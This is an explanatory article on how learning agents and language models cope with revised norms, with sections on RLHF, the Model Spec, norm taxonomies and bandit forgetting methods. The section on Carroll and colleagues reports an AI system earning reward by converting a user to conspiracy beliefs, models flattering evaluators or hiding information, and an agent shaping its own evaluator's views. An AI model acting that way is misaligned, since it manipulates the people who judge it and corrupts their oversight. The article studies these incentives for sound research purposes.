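# How learning agents adapt when their rules change

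## What changes when a learning agent's rules are revised

A learning agent is a program that acquires its behaviour from experience. It acts, receives a judgement on the result, and shifts towards behaviour that is judged well. The rules behind these judgements change as companies rewrite their guidelines and people run into situations that nobody foresaw. An agent that learned under the old rules keeps following them until it receives new feedback, training or instructions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with such agents, studies this problem, which has become a practical one for companies that train language models on human judgements.

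Here, a norm is a rule that requires, allows or forbids some behaviour in a given situation. People write norms down in documents such as staff handbooks and published guidelines. A revision replaces one set of norms with another.

### From a fixed reward to a changing one

Reinforcement learning treats an agent's activity as a sequence of steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and it receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its learned mapping from states to actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

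$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

The expectation averages over everything that might happen when the agent starts in $s_0$ and follows $\pi$. For a language model, the state can be the conversation so far, the action an answer, and the reward a score for that answer.

The reward function $R$ in this formula has no time index, so the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. This assumption means that there is one optimal policy to look for and that every observation, however old, is evidence about it.

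If the reward depends on the date, written $r_t(s, a)$, the learning problem is non-stationary, which means that its rewards or its dynamics change over time. The best policy then depends on the rules currently in force. Theorists measure an agent's losses against this changing policy and call the shortfall dynamic regret. Data from before a revision can also make the agent's estimates less accurate. Suppose an agent values an action by the average of all the rewards it has received for it, and the action earned 1 on each of 1,000 trials before a revision cut the reward to 0. After $n$ more trials the average is $1000/(1000+n)$, so the estimate takes another 1,000 trials to fall to one half. An agent that instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward gets below one half in seven trials, but its estimate keeps fluctuating with noisy rewards even when no rule has changed.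 An agent's adaptation lag is the amount of new experience it needs after a revision before it mostly follows the new norm.

A trained agent can fail to learn that a rule has been loosened, because it mostly repeats what has worked. If an action that used to be penalized becomes acceptable, an agent that has stopped trying it never receives the reward that would reveal the change.

We can recover a fixed reward function by making the norms one of its inputs. Let $n_t$ be the norms in force at time $t$, and write $r_t(s,a) = R(s, n_t, a)$, where $R$ stays constant and only $n_t$ changes. If the agent can observe $n_t$, for example by reading the current rules, it doesn't have to infer the change. But it must have learned how its behaviour should depend on the norms, including norms that never came up in its training.

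### Norm, evaluator and policy

An evaluator applies the norms and assigns the agent's rewards. The evaluator can be a person who grades answers, a second model, or a program that checks the result. The agent learns its policy from these rewards, not directly from the norms. The norms, the evaluator, and the policy can each change without the others changing.

Suppose a shop accepts returned goods for 30 days, and a supervisor reviews the refunds every evening and tells the clerk which ones were right. On 1 March the owner shortens the period to 14 days. If the supervisor misses the memo, she keeps approving refunds on day 20, and the clerk, who relies only on her feedback, becomes more confident in breaking the rule. Once she reads the memo she starts to object, but the clerk's habit takes another week to change. During that week, the evaluator (the supervisor) agrees with the norm (the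 owner's rule), but the policy (the clerk's habit) does not. The evaluator can also change alone. A new supervisor who dislikes refunds might object to one on day 10, and the clerk would learn a rule that the owner never made. The policy can also change alone, for example if the clerk takes a course on refund fraud and begins turning away honest customers.

A refund on day 20 doesn't show whether the supervisor missed the memo or the clerk is slow to adapt. More practice under the same supervisor helps if the clerk is slow, but makes matters worse if the supervisor is still applying the old rule. Anyone who wants to correct the behaviour has to check separately whether the supervisor's verdicts match the rule and whether the clerk's actions match those verdicts.

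The example also shows that a revision changes the right answer in only some cases. A return on day 20 is a changed case, because it used to qualify for a refund and no longer does. Returns on day 5 and day 40 are unchanged cases, because the clerk should accept the first and refuse the second under both rules. A clerk who reacts to the memo by refusing every return handles the changed cases correctly but wrongly refuses returns on day 5.

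### How a norm reaches an agent

The most direct way to teach an agent a norm is through a reward that a person or program computes from the agent's behaviour, such as a penalty for each collision. People can also give demonstrations, which are examples of right behaviour for the agent to imitate. A third method, common for language models, is preference comparison, in which an evaluator sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. All three methods train the agent by adjusting the numerical weights of its network, and nobody can edit a norm in those weights the way they would edit a sentence.

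The remaining route is text that the model reads at run time. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour, called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users, and has the model follow the higher authority when they conflict. Such instructions can change behaviour at once, without retraining. They work only because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions, so this route still relies on the weights.

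Preference training deserves a closer look because so much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from it. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a general language model on good examples. The model then produces pairs of answers $y_0$ and $y_1$ to a prompt $x$, and human evaluators choose between them. From these choices the developers fit a reward model $r$, a network that gives each answer a score, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that

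$$p(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$$

The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers $y_1$. It depends only on the difference $d$ between the two scores. If $y_1$ scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%. In the last stage, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model takes the place of the human evaluators, but it reflects their judgements at the time they made them, so its scores stay the same if the norm later changes. Developers then need new comparisons or a way to identify which old pairs still hold.

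Developers usually add a brake to the last stage. They subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of the language model from before this stage began, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its purpose is to keep the model's language intact and to stop it from chasing errors in the reward model. After a revision it has a side effect, which the optimum of this expression makes visible:

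$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{new}})}{\pi^*(y_{\text{old}})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{old}})} + \frac{r(y_{\text{new}}) - r(y_{\text{old}})}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model learned under the old norm and favours the old answer by 99 to 1. The reward for the new answer must exceed the reward for the old one by about $4.6\beta$ for the two answers to become equally likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the required difference is 0.46, which corresponds to evaluators preferring the new answer in 61 out of 100 comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, they would have to prefer it in 99 out of 100. A strong penalty therefore holds the model to the old norm in cases where the norm has changed, but it also protects the unchanged cases, where the reference model was already right.

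### Relaxation, strengthening and alteration

Some revisions are harder for an agent to adapt to than others. A useful classification comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act in a shared environment under common norms. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) starts from the premise that a designer cannot anticipate every state a system will reach, and that the system's objectives also change. Stanczak and colleagues make a similar argument from economics, comparing a reward function to an incomplete contract, which cannot provide for every situation. The 2018 paper is a preliminary study without experiments, but its definitions are exact.

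In this framework, a norm has four parts: a condition under which it applies, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline after which it lapses, and a sanction. A path is one possible course of events, and $Viol(N)$ is the set of paths that violate at least one norm in the set $N$. A revision from $N$ to $N^R$ is a relaxation if $Viol(N^R)$ is a proper subset of $Viol(N)$, and a strengthening if $Viol(N)$ is a proper subset of $Viol(N^R)$. Every other revision is an alteration.

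Dell'Anna and colleagues take their examples from road traffic. On a road 10 km long, a norm forbids cars to exceed 15 km/h, while the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so cars that obey the norm take too long. Raising the limit to 20 km/h is a relaxation and cuts the trip to 30 minutes. Applying the old limit only in heavy traffic would also be a relaxation. Their example of strengthening is a 50 km/h limit, meant to reduce noise, which the designer extends to the area around the road so that drivers do not accelerate as soon as they leave it. Their example of alteration involves two cars at opposite ends of a narrow stretch. The old norm requires the first car to go and the second to wait, and the new one reverses the order, so neither norm's set of violations contains the other's.

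The sanction for breaking a rule can change while the rule itself stays the same. If the speeding fine drops from 10,000 euros to 5, the same speeds are still violations, but more drivers will speed. For a learning agent, such a change alters the reward $r_t$ but not which cases are violations, and an agent that sees only rewards may well mistake it for a relaxation of the rule.

If an agent that obeyed the old norms perfectly ignores a relaxation, it still breaks no rule but misses the newly permitted options. If it ignores a strengthening, it may start breaking rules immediately. Ignoring an alteration can cause both problems. For language models, relaxations are rarer than they seem because the model usually has a standing duty to help. When a developer lifts a ban on a topic, refusing to discuss it was right before and is wrong now, so the revision permits one behaviour and forbids another.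 That makes it an alteration under the 2018 definitions, even if the company calls it a relaxation.

The definitions also assume a perfect monitor for each norm, an evaluator who never errs or falls behind. They classify changes in the norm but don't cover cases where a supervisor is unaware of a change.

### Revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024 and revises it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and on August 18, 2026. Another followed on October 29, 2026.

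The update of December 18, 2025 added a section of principles for users aged 13 to 17. With these users, the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay and should not help them conceal harm. When it detects a credible risk, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. OpenAI presented the section as building on safety rules that already applied to everyone, and in the terms above it is mainly a strengthening. If the earlier rules let the model join in a violent horror story, then a 15-year-old's request for one is a changed case, while an adult's request is an unchanged case, even if the wording is identical. A model that learns from the new section to refuse violent roleplay with all users has applied the change too broadly. To learn the narrower rule, it needs some evidence of the user's age.

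The October 2026 revision is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The new name changes the written rules but presumably doesn't change which answers are right.

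It can be difficult to find the cases that a revision changes. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle on side effects, under which a model acting on a user's behalf should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. The October 2026 changelog makes this a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the principle had previously been at root level, the highest. On paper the change relaxes the rule, but he also reports a language model's assessment that users could already override the principle under the old text. If so, the change makes no difference in any case.

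OpenAI acknowledges a gap between its written rules and its models' behaviour. In a March 2026 article, the company said that it usually writes the Model Spec for a point up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind updates. It added that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said again when the October version appeared that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, and that it was exploring new training methods.

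An evaluator can also apply different rules from the ones an agent learned. Alongside the March article, OpenAI released a set of tests for compliance with the Model Spec, and its newer models scored better than its older ones. The company attributes most of the difference to real improvement, but a small part arises because the tests applied newer rules to older models.

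## Which changes the agent should follow

An agent that follows every change in its feedback will keep up with real revisions, but it will also copy its evaluator's mistakes and may learn to manipulate her. In the shop example, the clerk's supervisor has always approved refunds on day 20, but one evening she objects to one. The owner may have shortened the return period, which is a deliberate revision. Or the owner may have done nothing, but the supervisor and her colleagues have come to think that three weeks is too long, which is a gradual drift in people's views. She may have misread the receipt, which is an evaluator error. Or the clerk may have caused the change himself, by complaining every evening about dishonest customers until she began to share his suspicion.

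The clerk hears the same objection in all these cases, but he shouldn't always respond the same way. He should follow the owner's revision immediately and ignore the misread receipt. If the supervisor's views have drifted, he needs to know whether she has the authority to set the rule or only to apply it. He should be most suspicious of a change he caused himself. An agent rewarded for approval can get more reward by behaving better or by changing what the evaluator approves of, and the reward is the same either way.

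### Separating a change of view from noise

Human evaluators contradict themselves even when nobody has revised anything. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with a hard moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of these appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed responses from the 404 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

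On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved difficult trade-offs. Inconsistency on this scale produces many apparent changes. An evaluator who randomly departs from her usual answer 10% of the time will contradict herself on 18% of the cases she judges twice.

But random slips don't explain everything. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and the models' predictions agreed less the further apart two sessions were. If the slips were independent, sessions a day apart would differ as much as sessions two weeks apart. Some participants considered fewer features as the study went on. An agent should follow that change if it came from reflection and ignore it if it came from boredom. Preference comparisons record only choices, and Keswani and colleagues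 point out that choices alone reveal little about how and why people change their minds.

The instability also made people harder to predict. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, trained models had an error rate 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants, and that error rate rose over time.

### One action, two judgements

Averaging repeated answers reduces noise, but it doesn't help when the agent itself changes the evaluator's views. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced a formal model of this situation, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). It consists of five parts:

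$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

As in ordinary reinforcement learning, $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state. The next cognitive state can depend on the agent's action $a_t$, so the agent can change the person who evaluates it.

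In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a believer at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural, sceptical state. Sceptical Bob gives a reward of 10 to doing nothing and −100 to showing conspiracy theories. Bob the believer gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing them. Showing conspiracy theories in the same state can therefore earn −100 or 100, depending on which Bob judges it. No behaviour is best by both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

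The previous section recovered a fixed reward function by making the norms in force one of its inputs. Carroll and colleagues show that doing the same with $\theta$ does not remove the difficulty. If the reward depends on the current $\theta$, the designer has decided that Bob's current view always counts, even if the system gave it to him. Making the norms an input works well when the clerk cannot influence the shop owner's rule, but it becomes risky once the clerk can talk the owner into a different one.

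### Whose judgement should count

A designer has to choose which Bob's judgement the system should maximise. Over ten steps, the two simplest behaviours earn these totals:

| Whose judgement counts | Bob at the start | Never show conspiracies | Always show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Sceptic | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | Sceptic | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he was at the start | Sceptic | 100 | −1,000 |
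| Bob as he was at the start | Believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Judging each step by Bob's current view, which the paper calls real-time reward, makes converting him worthwhile. The system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the next nine. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's view at that moment.

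The system's choice depends on its planning horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. Over two steps, converting Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so it converts him. The paper also proves a more general result for problems with two reward functions where the person can't change back. If the influenced person's long-run average reward is higher than the best available without influence, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal. Shortening the horizon doesn't always help, however. Clickbait earns a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it.

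Judging the whole sequence by Bob's final view gives the system an even stronger incentive to convert him, because the sceptic's objection to the first step no longer counts. The incentive exists even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which evaluators judge a finished answer and a model can get better ratings by flattering them or hiding information. The comparison is loose, and they also list the same training method under an objective that looks only one step ahead.

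If the system judges outcomes by Bob's initial view, it protects him when he starts as a sceptic. When he starts as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy content and converts him back if he becomes sceptical. This is called reward lock-in. It can arise when developers train a reward model once and then optimise the system for it over long interactions. Retraining the reward model from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask for the same content again.

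Freezing the initial view doesn't even guarantee that the person stays the same. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that maximises his initial judgement encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, although his actual reward as a poet is −10 at every step.

Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives:

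- The system can judge by the views a person would have had without it. This allows natural change but rules out helping people improve on it, and it can still push the poet into his unhappy career.
- It can maximise real-time reward on condition that people's views develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal behaviour.
- It can consider only the next step, which leads to clickbait.
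- It can maximise one reward function that the designer has picked as the right one, which leaves the designer to justify the choice.
- It can act only when every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing.

The paper proposes the last objective itself and calls behaviour that meets it unambiguously desirable. A policy $\pi$ must satisfy $EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every version $\theta$ of the person, where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by $R_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This objective can make the system too cautious. Sceptical Bob objects to every conspiracy the system could show, so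 in his case only doing nothing passes.

It may be impossible to choose the right objective from the mathematics alone. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges in this state, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her problem has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's, but many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy recommender. If those intuitions are right, any general objective that treats the two problems alike will give the wrong answer in one of them.

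The authors conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can act only where the benefit is unambiguous and often do nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The authors remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of acceptable influence. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows every reward function. They suggest that the same model could describe a society's changing norms, with each $\theta$ standing for the collective view at a given time, but they leave this to others.

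Some researchers have proposed ways around the choice between past and present views. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that satisfying expressed preferences is the wrong target, because a system can do so either by respecting people's agency or by shaping what they want. They would have developers govern how preferences form, which still requires a view on which influences are legitimate. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who recommends a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. Someone then has to choose the weights. In Bob's case, equal weights still favour showing him the conspiracies, which averages 0 per step across the two Bobs, compared with −45 for doing nothing. The sceptical Bob would need about 65% of the weight for his view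 to prevail.

### How an assistant can slow its users down

Reward lock-in can also arise without any incentive to influence people. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that faithfully learns its user's values holds her back merely because its picture of her is out of date. The model has three quantities, each a point in a space of values. $V$ is the user's current values, $M$ is the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ is the set of values that would serve her best under present conditions. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, they change as follows:

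$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda (V - M), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha (M - V) + w (E - V)$$

The assistant's estimate moves towards the user's values at rate $\lambda$. The user learns from her environment at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls her back towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but acknowledges that the term is unusual and that $\alpha$ can also be read as a form of AI influence.

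Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed $v$. After a while, all three quantities move at that speed and the gaps between them stay constant. Setting $dM/dt = v$ in the first equation gives $V - M = v/\lambda$. Substituting this into the second equation, with $dV/dt = v$, gives

$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w(E - V), \qquad \text{so} \qquad E - V = \frac{v\,(1 + \alpha/\lambda)}{w}$$

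The paper derives the same result in the form $V - E = -\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$.

With $v = 0.001$, $w = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the user's values lag the environment by 0.06. Without the assistant ($\alpha = 0$), they would lag by 0.02. Her values therefore suit the conditions of 60 steps ago instead of 20. The assistant triples her lag because its pull on her ($\alpha$) is twice the rate at which it updates its estimate ($\lambda$). If it updated its estimate much faster, $\alpha/\lambda$ would approach zero, and so would the extra lag.

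The user is unlikely to notice. The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is $v/\lambda$, or 0.02 here, however strongly the assistant pulls. In the model, users rely on an assistant less as this gap grows, but at the default sensitivity, a gap of 0.02 still gives a 99.8% probability of use. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because a user and an assistant that agree can both be out of date.

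The lag can also slow down society as a whole. In an extension, the environment is partly made by people, so that institutions move towards the population's average values at rate $\kappa$. If outside forces alone would move the environment at speed $v_{\text{exo}}$, its actual speed becomes

$$v_{ss} = \frac{v_{\text{exo}}}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.05$ and the other values as before, the environment moves at half of $v_{\text{exo}}$ without assistants and at a quarter with them.

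### Simulated shocks, and what the result assumes

The researchers also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, by default over 10,000 steps, with values in 60 dimensions. Under steady drift, a stronger pull left users further from the environment and with lower utility, a measure of how well their values suited it. The researchers also simulated sudden shifts, which resemble a revision more closely than drift. They counted how many steps average utility took to return to 90% of its earlier level after a shift of 0.8 units. Recovery took longer as $\alpha$ increased, and recovery times rose sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

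A shorter run of 150 steps included an extreme shift of 1.5 units at step 30. A population with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while one with $\alpha = 0.5$ stayed far from the new environment and continued to use its assistants. The paper calls this second population trapped, but "delayed" would be more accurate, because a proof in the appendix shows that any such displacement eventually decays. With the other parameters at their default values, the equations imply that about 37% of the gap remains after 120 steps at $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with 6% at $\alpha = 0.1$. The delay can still do lasting harm if another shift arrives before the first gap has closed.

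Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing the assistant's pull, $\alpha$, whenever the user is far from $E$. In their simulation, reducing $\alpha$ alone left the assistant's estimate near the old values, which drew the user back once $\alpha$ recovered. Raising $\lambda$ at the same time prevented this. A real assistant couldn't measure the distance to $E$ directly, so they say it would need a substitute signal.

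The result depends heavily on what $E$ represents. The model assumes that the environment always moves in the right direction, so any lag counts as a loss. The paper acknowledges that lag protects people if society is drifting towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, but the equations still count that lag as a loss.

The assistant also has a narrow role, since it learns only from the user's past and influences her only by pulling her towards it. A useful assistant might also tell her about changes in the world and so increase $w$. In the example above, it would have to triple her rate of learning, from 0.05 to 0.15, to cancel its own pull. The paper considers only the opposite possibility, an assistant that filters what she sees and makes her learn more slowly.

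If everyone faces the same environment, social influence does not change the population's average lag, so the formula for that average can leave it out. Social influence does matter when groups face different environments, because strong social ties then pull them all towards a common average that may suit none of them. These results come from theory and simulation, and the parameters were not fitted to data on real users.

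### How often to revise the rules

People who set rules face a similar choice between stability and speed. Rules that are rarely revised go out of date, but agents may not keep up with frequent revisions. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman tested this in a simulation where both the regulator and the agents it regulated were learning. Five players took turns consuming a shared resource, up to 1,500 units each time. After every five turns, the resource $R$ grew by $0.3R(1 - R/50{,}000)$, so it regrew fastest at 25,000 units and not at all once it was empty. A sixth agent, the regulator, set a limit on consumption and a fine for exceeding it. Its reward was the players' combined reward.

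In the first experiment, the regulator could revise the norm every 50, 100, 200 or 500 player turns. An episode lasted up to 1,000 turns, which allowed between two and 20 settings of the norm, depending on the interval. The second experiment kept the interval at 100 turns and fixed the fine's multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

Frequent revision generally worked better. With revisions every 50 turns, total consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, the highest of the four conditions, compared with the roughly 750,000 that a resource kept at 25,000 units would supply. Around the 4,000th episode, consumption with 50-turn revisions fell by about a third, which the authors tentatively attribute to unstable training. With revisions every 200 turns, consumption didn't stabilise at the level of the two faster conditions, and with revisions every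 500 turns it never reached that level. Fine multipliers of 2 and 3 led to higher consumption than 0.5 and 1. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier didn't noticeably help.

Much of the advantage of frequent revision comes from how quickly the resource can run out. If all five players take the maximum, they use up 25,000 units in 25 turns, so a regulator that acts every 500 turns can't intervene in time. It also gets fewer opportunities to learn, as Cheang and colleagues note. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of up-to-date norms from the benefit of a better-trained regulator.

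Unlike many agents, the players could also observe the current limit and fine at every turn. Over thousands of episodes they could learn how to respond to different limits, so a revision only changed one of their inputs and required no new training. An agent whose norms are in its weights has to relearn after each revision. If relearning takes 40 turns and the norm changes every 50, the agent follows the current norm only 20% of the time. If the norm changes every 500 turns, this rises to 92%.

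A simple calculation shows how the best interval depends on the lag. Suppose conditions drift so that the loss from an outdated norm grows by $g$ per step after each revision, and the agent loses an additional $c$ per step for the $L$ steps it needs to adapt. If revisions are $m$ steps apart, and $m$ is longer than $L$, the average loss per step is roughly

$$\frac{g m}{2} + \frac{c L}{m}$$

This is smallest at $m = \sqrt{2cL/g}$. With $g = 0.002$ and $c = 1$, the best interval between revisions is about 32 steps for an agent that adapts in one step and about 316 for an agent that needs 100. A rule-maker who doesn't know how slowly the agent learns can therefore easily revise too often.

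## Tracking rule changes that nobody announces

How quickly an agent adapts to an unannounced rule change depends on how much weight it gives to old evidence. An agent that forgets quickly learns the new rule sooner, but it also reacts more often to chance results. Researchers have studied this trade-off most closely in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, receives a reward for each choice, and has no changing state to track.

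### Two actions and a swap

Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while action B earns 1 with probability 0.1. One day the rule swaps the two. To begin with, let the evaluator score both actions at every step, including the one the agent did not take. The agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of each action's average reward and moves it a fraction $\alpha$, the step size, towards each new reward $r$:

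$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

Before the swap, the two estimates settle around 0.9 and 0.1. After $n$ further updates, their expected values are

$$Q_A = 0.1 + 0.8(1-\alpha)^n, \qquad Q_B = 0.9 - 0.8(1-\alpha)^n$$

The agent starts to prefer B when $(1-\alpha)^n$ falls to one half. That takes 7 updates at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 69 at $\alpha = 0.01$. An agent that averages all $N$ past observations needs $N$ more.

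Learning faster makes the estimates noisier. If single rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, an estimate with a constant step size has a persistent error of $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. Here $\sigma$ is 0.3, so the error is about 0.07 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $\alpha = 0.01$. These errors matter little when the actions' average rewards differ by 0.8. But if the two actions were rewarded with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ would rank them in the wrong order about 27% of the time, compared with about 2% for the learner with $\alpha = 0.01$.

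How fast a neural network adapts depends on its plasticity (its capacity to keep learning) as well as the step size, and long training can reduce plasticity.

### When the evaluator scores only the chosen action

Evaluators usually score only what the agent actually did, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate learns nothing new about B while it keeps choosing A. After the swap, A's estimate falls towards 0.1, but B's estimate is also 0.1, left over from the old rule. The agent switches to B only when a run of bad luck pushes A's estimate below B's. This typically happens within a few dozen steps at $\alpha = 0.1$, but it would typically take millions of steps for an agent that averages 1,000 old rewards.

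If the revision affects only B, an agent that no longer tries B will never find out. Suppose A still gives a reward 90% of the time, while B now gives one every time. To detect the change, the agent has to try B occasionally even though B looks worse. If it does so on 2% of its steps, with $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs 21 trials before B's estimate exceeds 0.9, or about 1,050 steps. Under the old rule, these trials reduce the average reward by 0.016 per step, and the agent has to keep making them because the change could come at any time. If B is a forbidden action, each trial also breaks the rule in force, which a designer may be unwilling to allow.

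Many algorithms use an upper confidence bound to decide when to explore. They add a bonus to each action's estimated reward, which is larger when fewer observations support the estimate, and take the action with the highest total. Discarding old observations removes outdated evidence. It also makes the bonus of an abandoned action grow until the agent tries that action again.

### Four ways to forget

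Discounting gives an observation that is $k$ steps old a weight of $\eta^k$, where $\eta$ is slightly below 1. The constant-step learner above does this with $\eta = 1 - \alpha$. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) extended the idea to problems with states. Before each episode, the agent refits its estimates with the most weight on recent data, adds a bonus where there is little weighted data, and then takes the actions with the highest totals. The designer has to choose $\eta$ in advance, and the best value depends on how much the rules will change. The weight on old data shrinks at the same rate whether or not the rules are changing, and it never reaches zero.

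A sliding window keeps the last $W$ observations, weights them equally and discards everything older. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) describes an agent that fits its estimates to the window, adds the bonus, takes the action that looks best, records the reward and drops the oldest record. In the two-action example, a window of 19 has the same standing error as $\alpha = 0.1$, but the agent takes 10 updates to prefer B after the swap, compared with 7 for the discounting learner. After 19 updates, however, the window contains nothing from the old rule, while the discounting learner still gives old evidence 14% of the weight. The designer again has to choose $W$ in advance, and risks mixing data from two rules if the window is too long or having too little data for reliable estimates if it is too short.

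With scheduled restarts, the agent learns normally for a fixed period, then erases its memory and starts again. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, built an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB that works this way. For every state and action, it stores a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. At each restart, it sets every Q-value to the highest possible total so that every action looks worth trying, and the values then fall as the agent gains experience. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, preferred restarts to the alternatives because restarts are simple and need little memory.

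The designer calculates the restart schedule from the expected amount of change. If the rules change just after a restart, the agent mixes old and new data until the next restart. If the rules don't change, the agent relearns everything unnecessarily. Touati and Vincent expect restarts to suit abrupt changes and discounting to suit gradual ones, and they cite an empirical comparison in bandit problems that supports this.

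Change detection avoids needless restarts by waiting for evidence. The agent monitors a statistic and restarts when the value is too unlikely under the old rule. Suppose it takes A repeatedly and counts the successes in blocks of 20. It expects 18 and restarts if it sees 14 or fewer. It will almost certainly detect the swap in the first full block afterward. But chance alone produces 14 or fewer successes in about 1.1% of blocks, which means a false alarm roughly every 1,800 steps. Lowering the threshold to 12 makes false alarms very rare but also makes the detector less sensitive. If A's success probability drops only to 0.7, the alarm goes off in 23% of blocks with a threshold of 12, compared with 58% with a threshold of 14.

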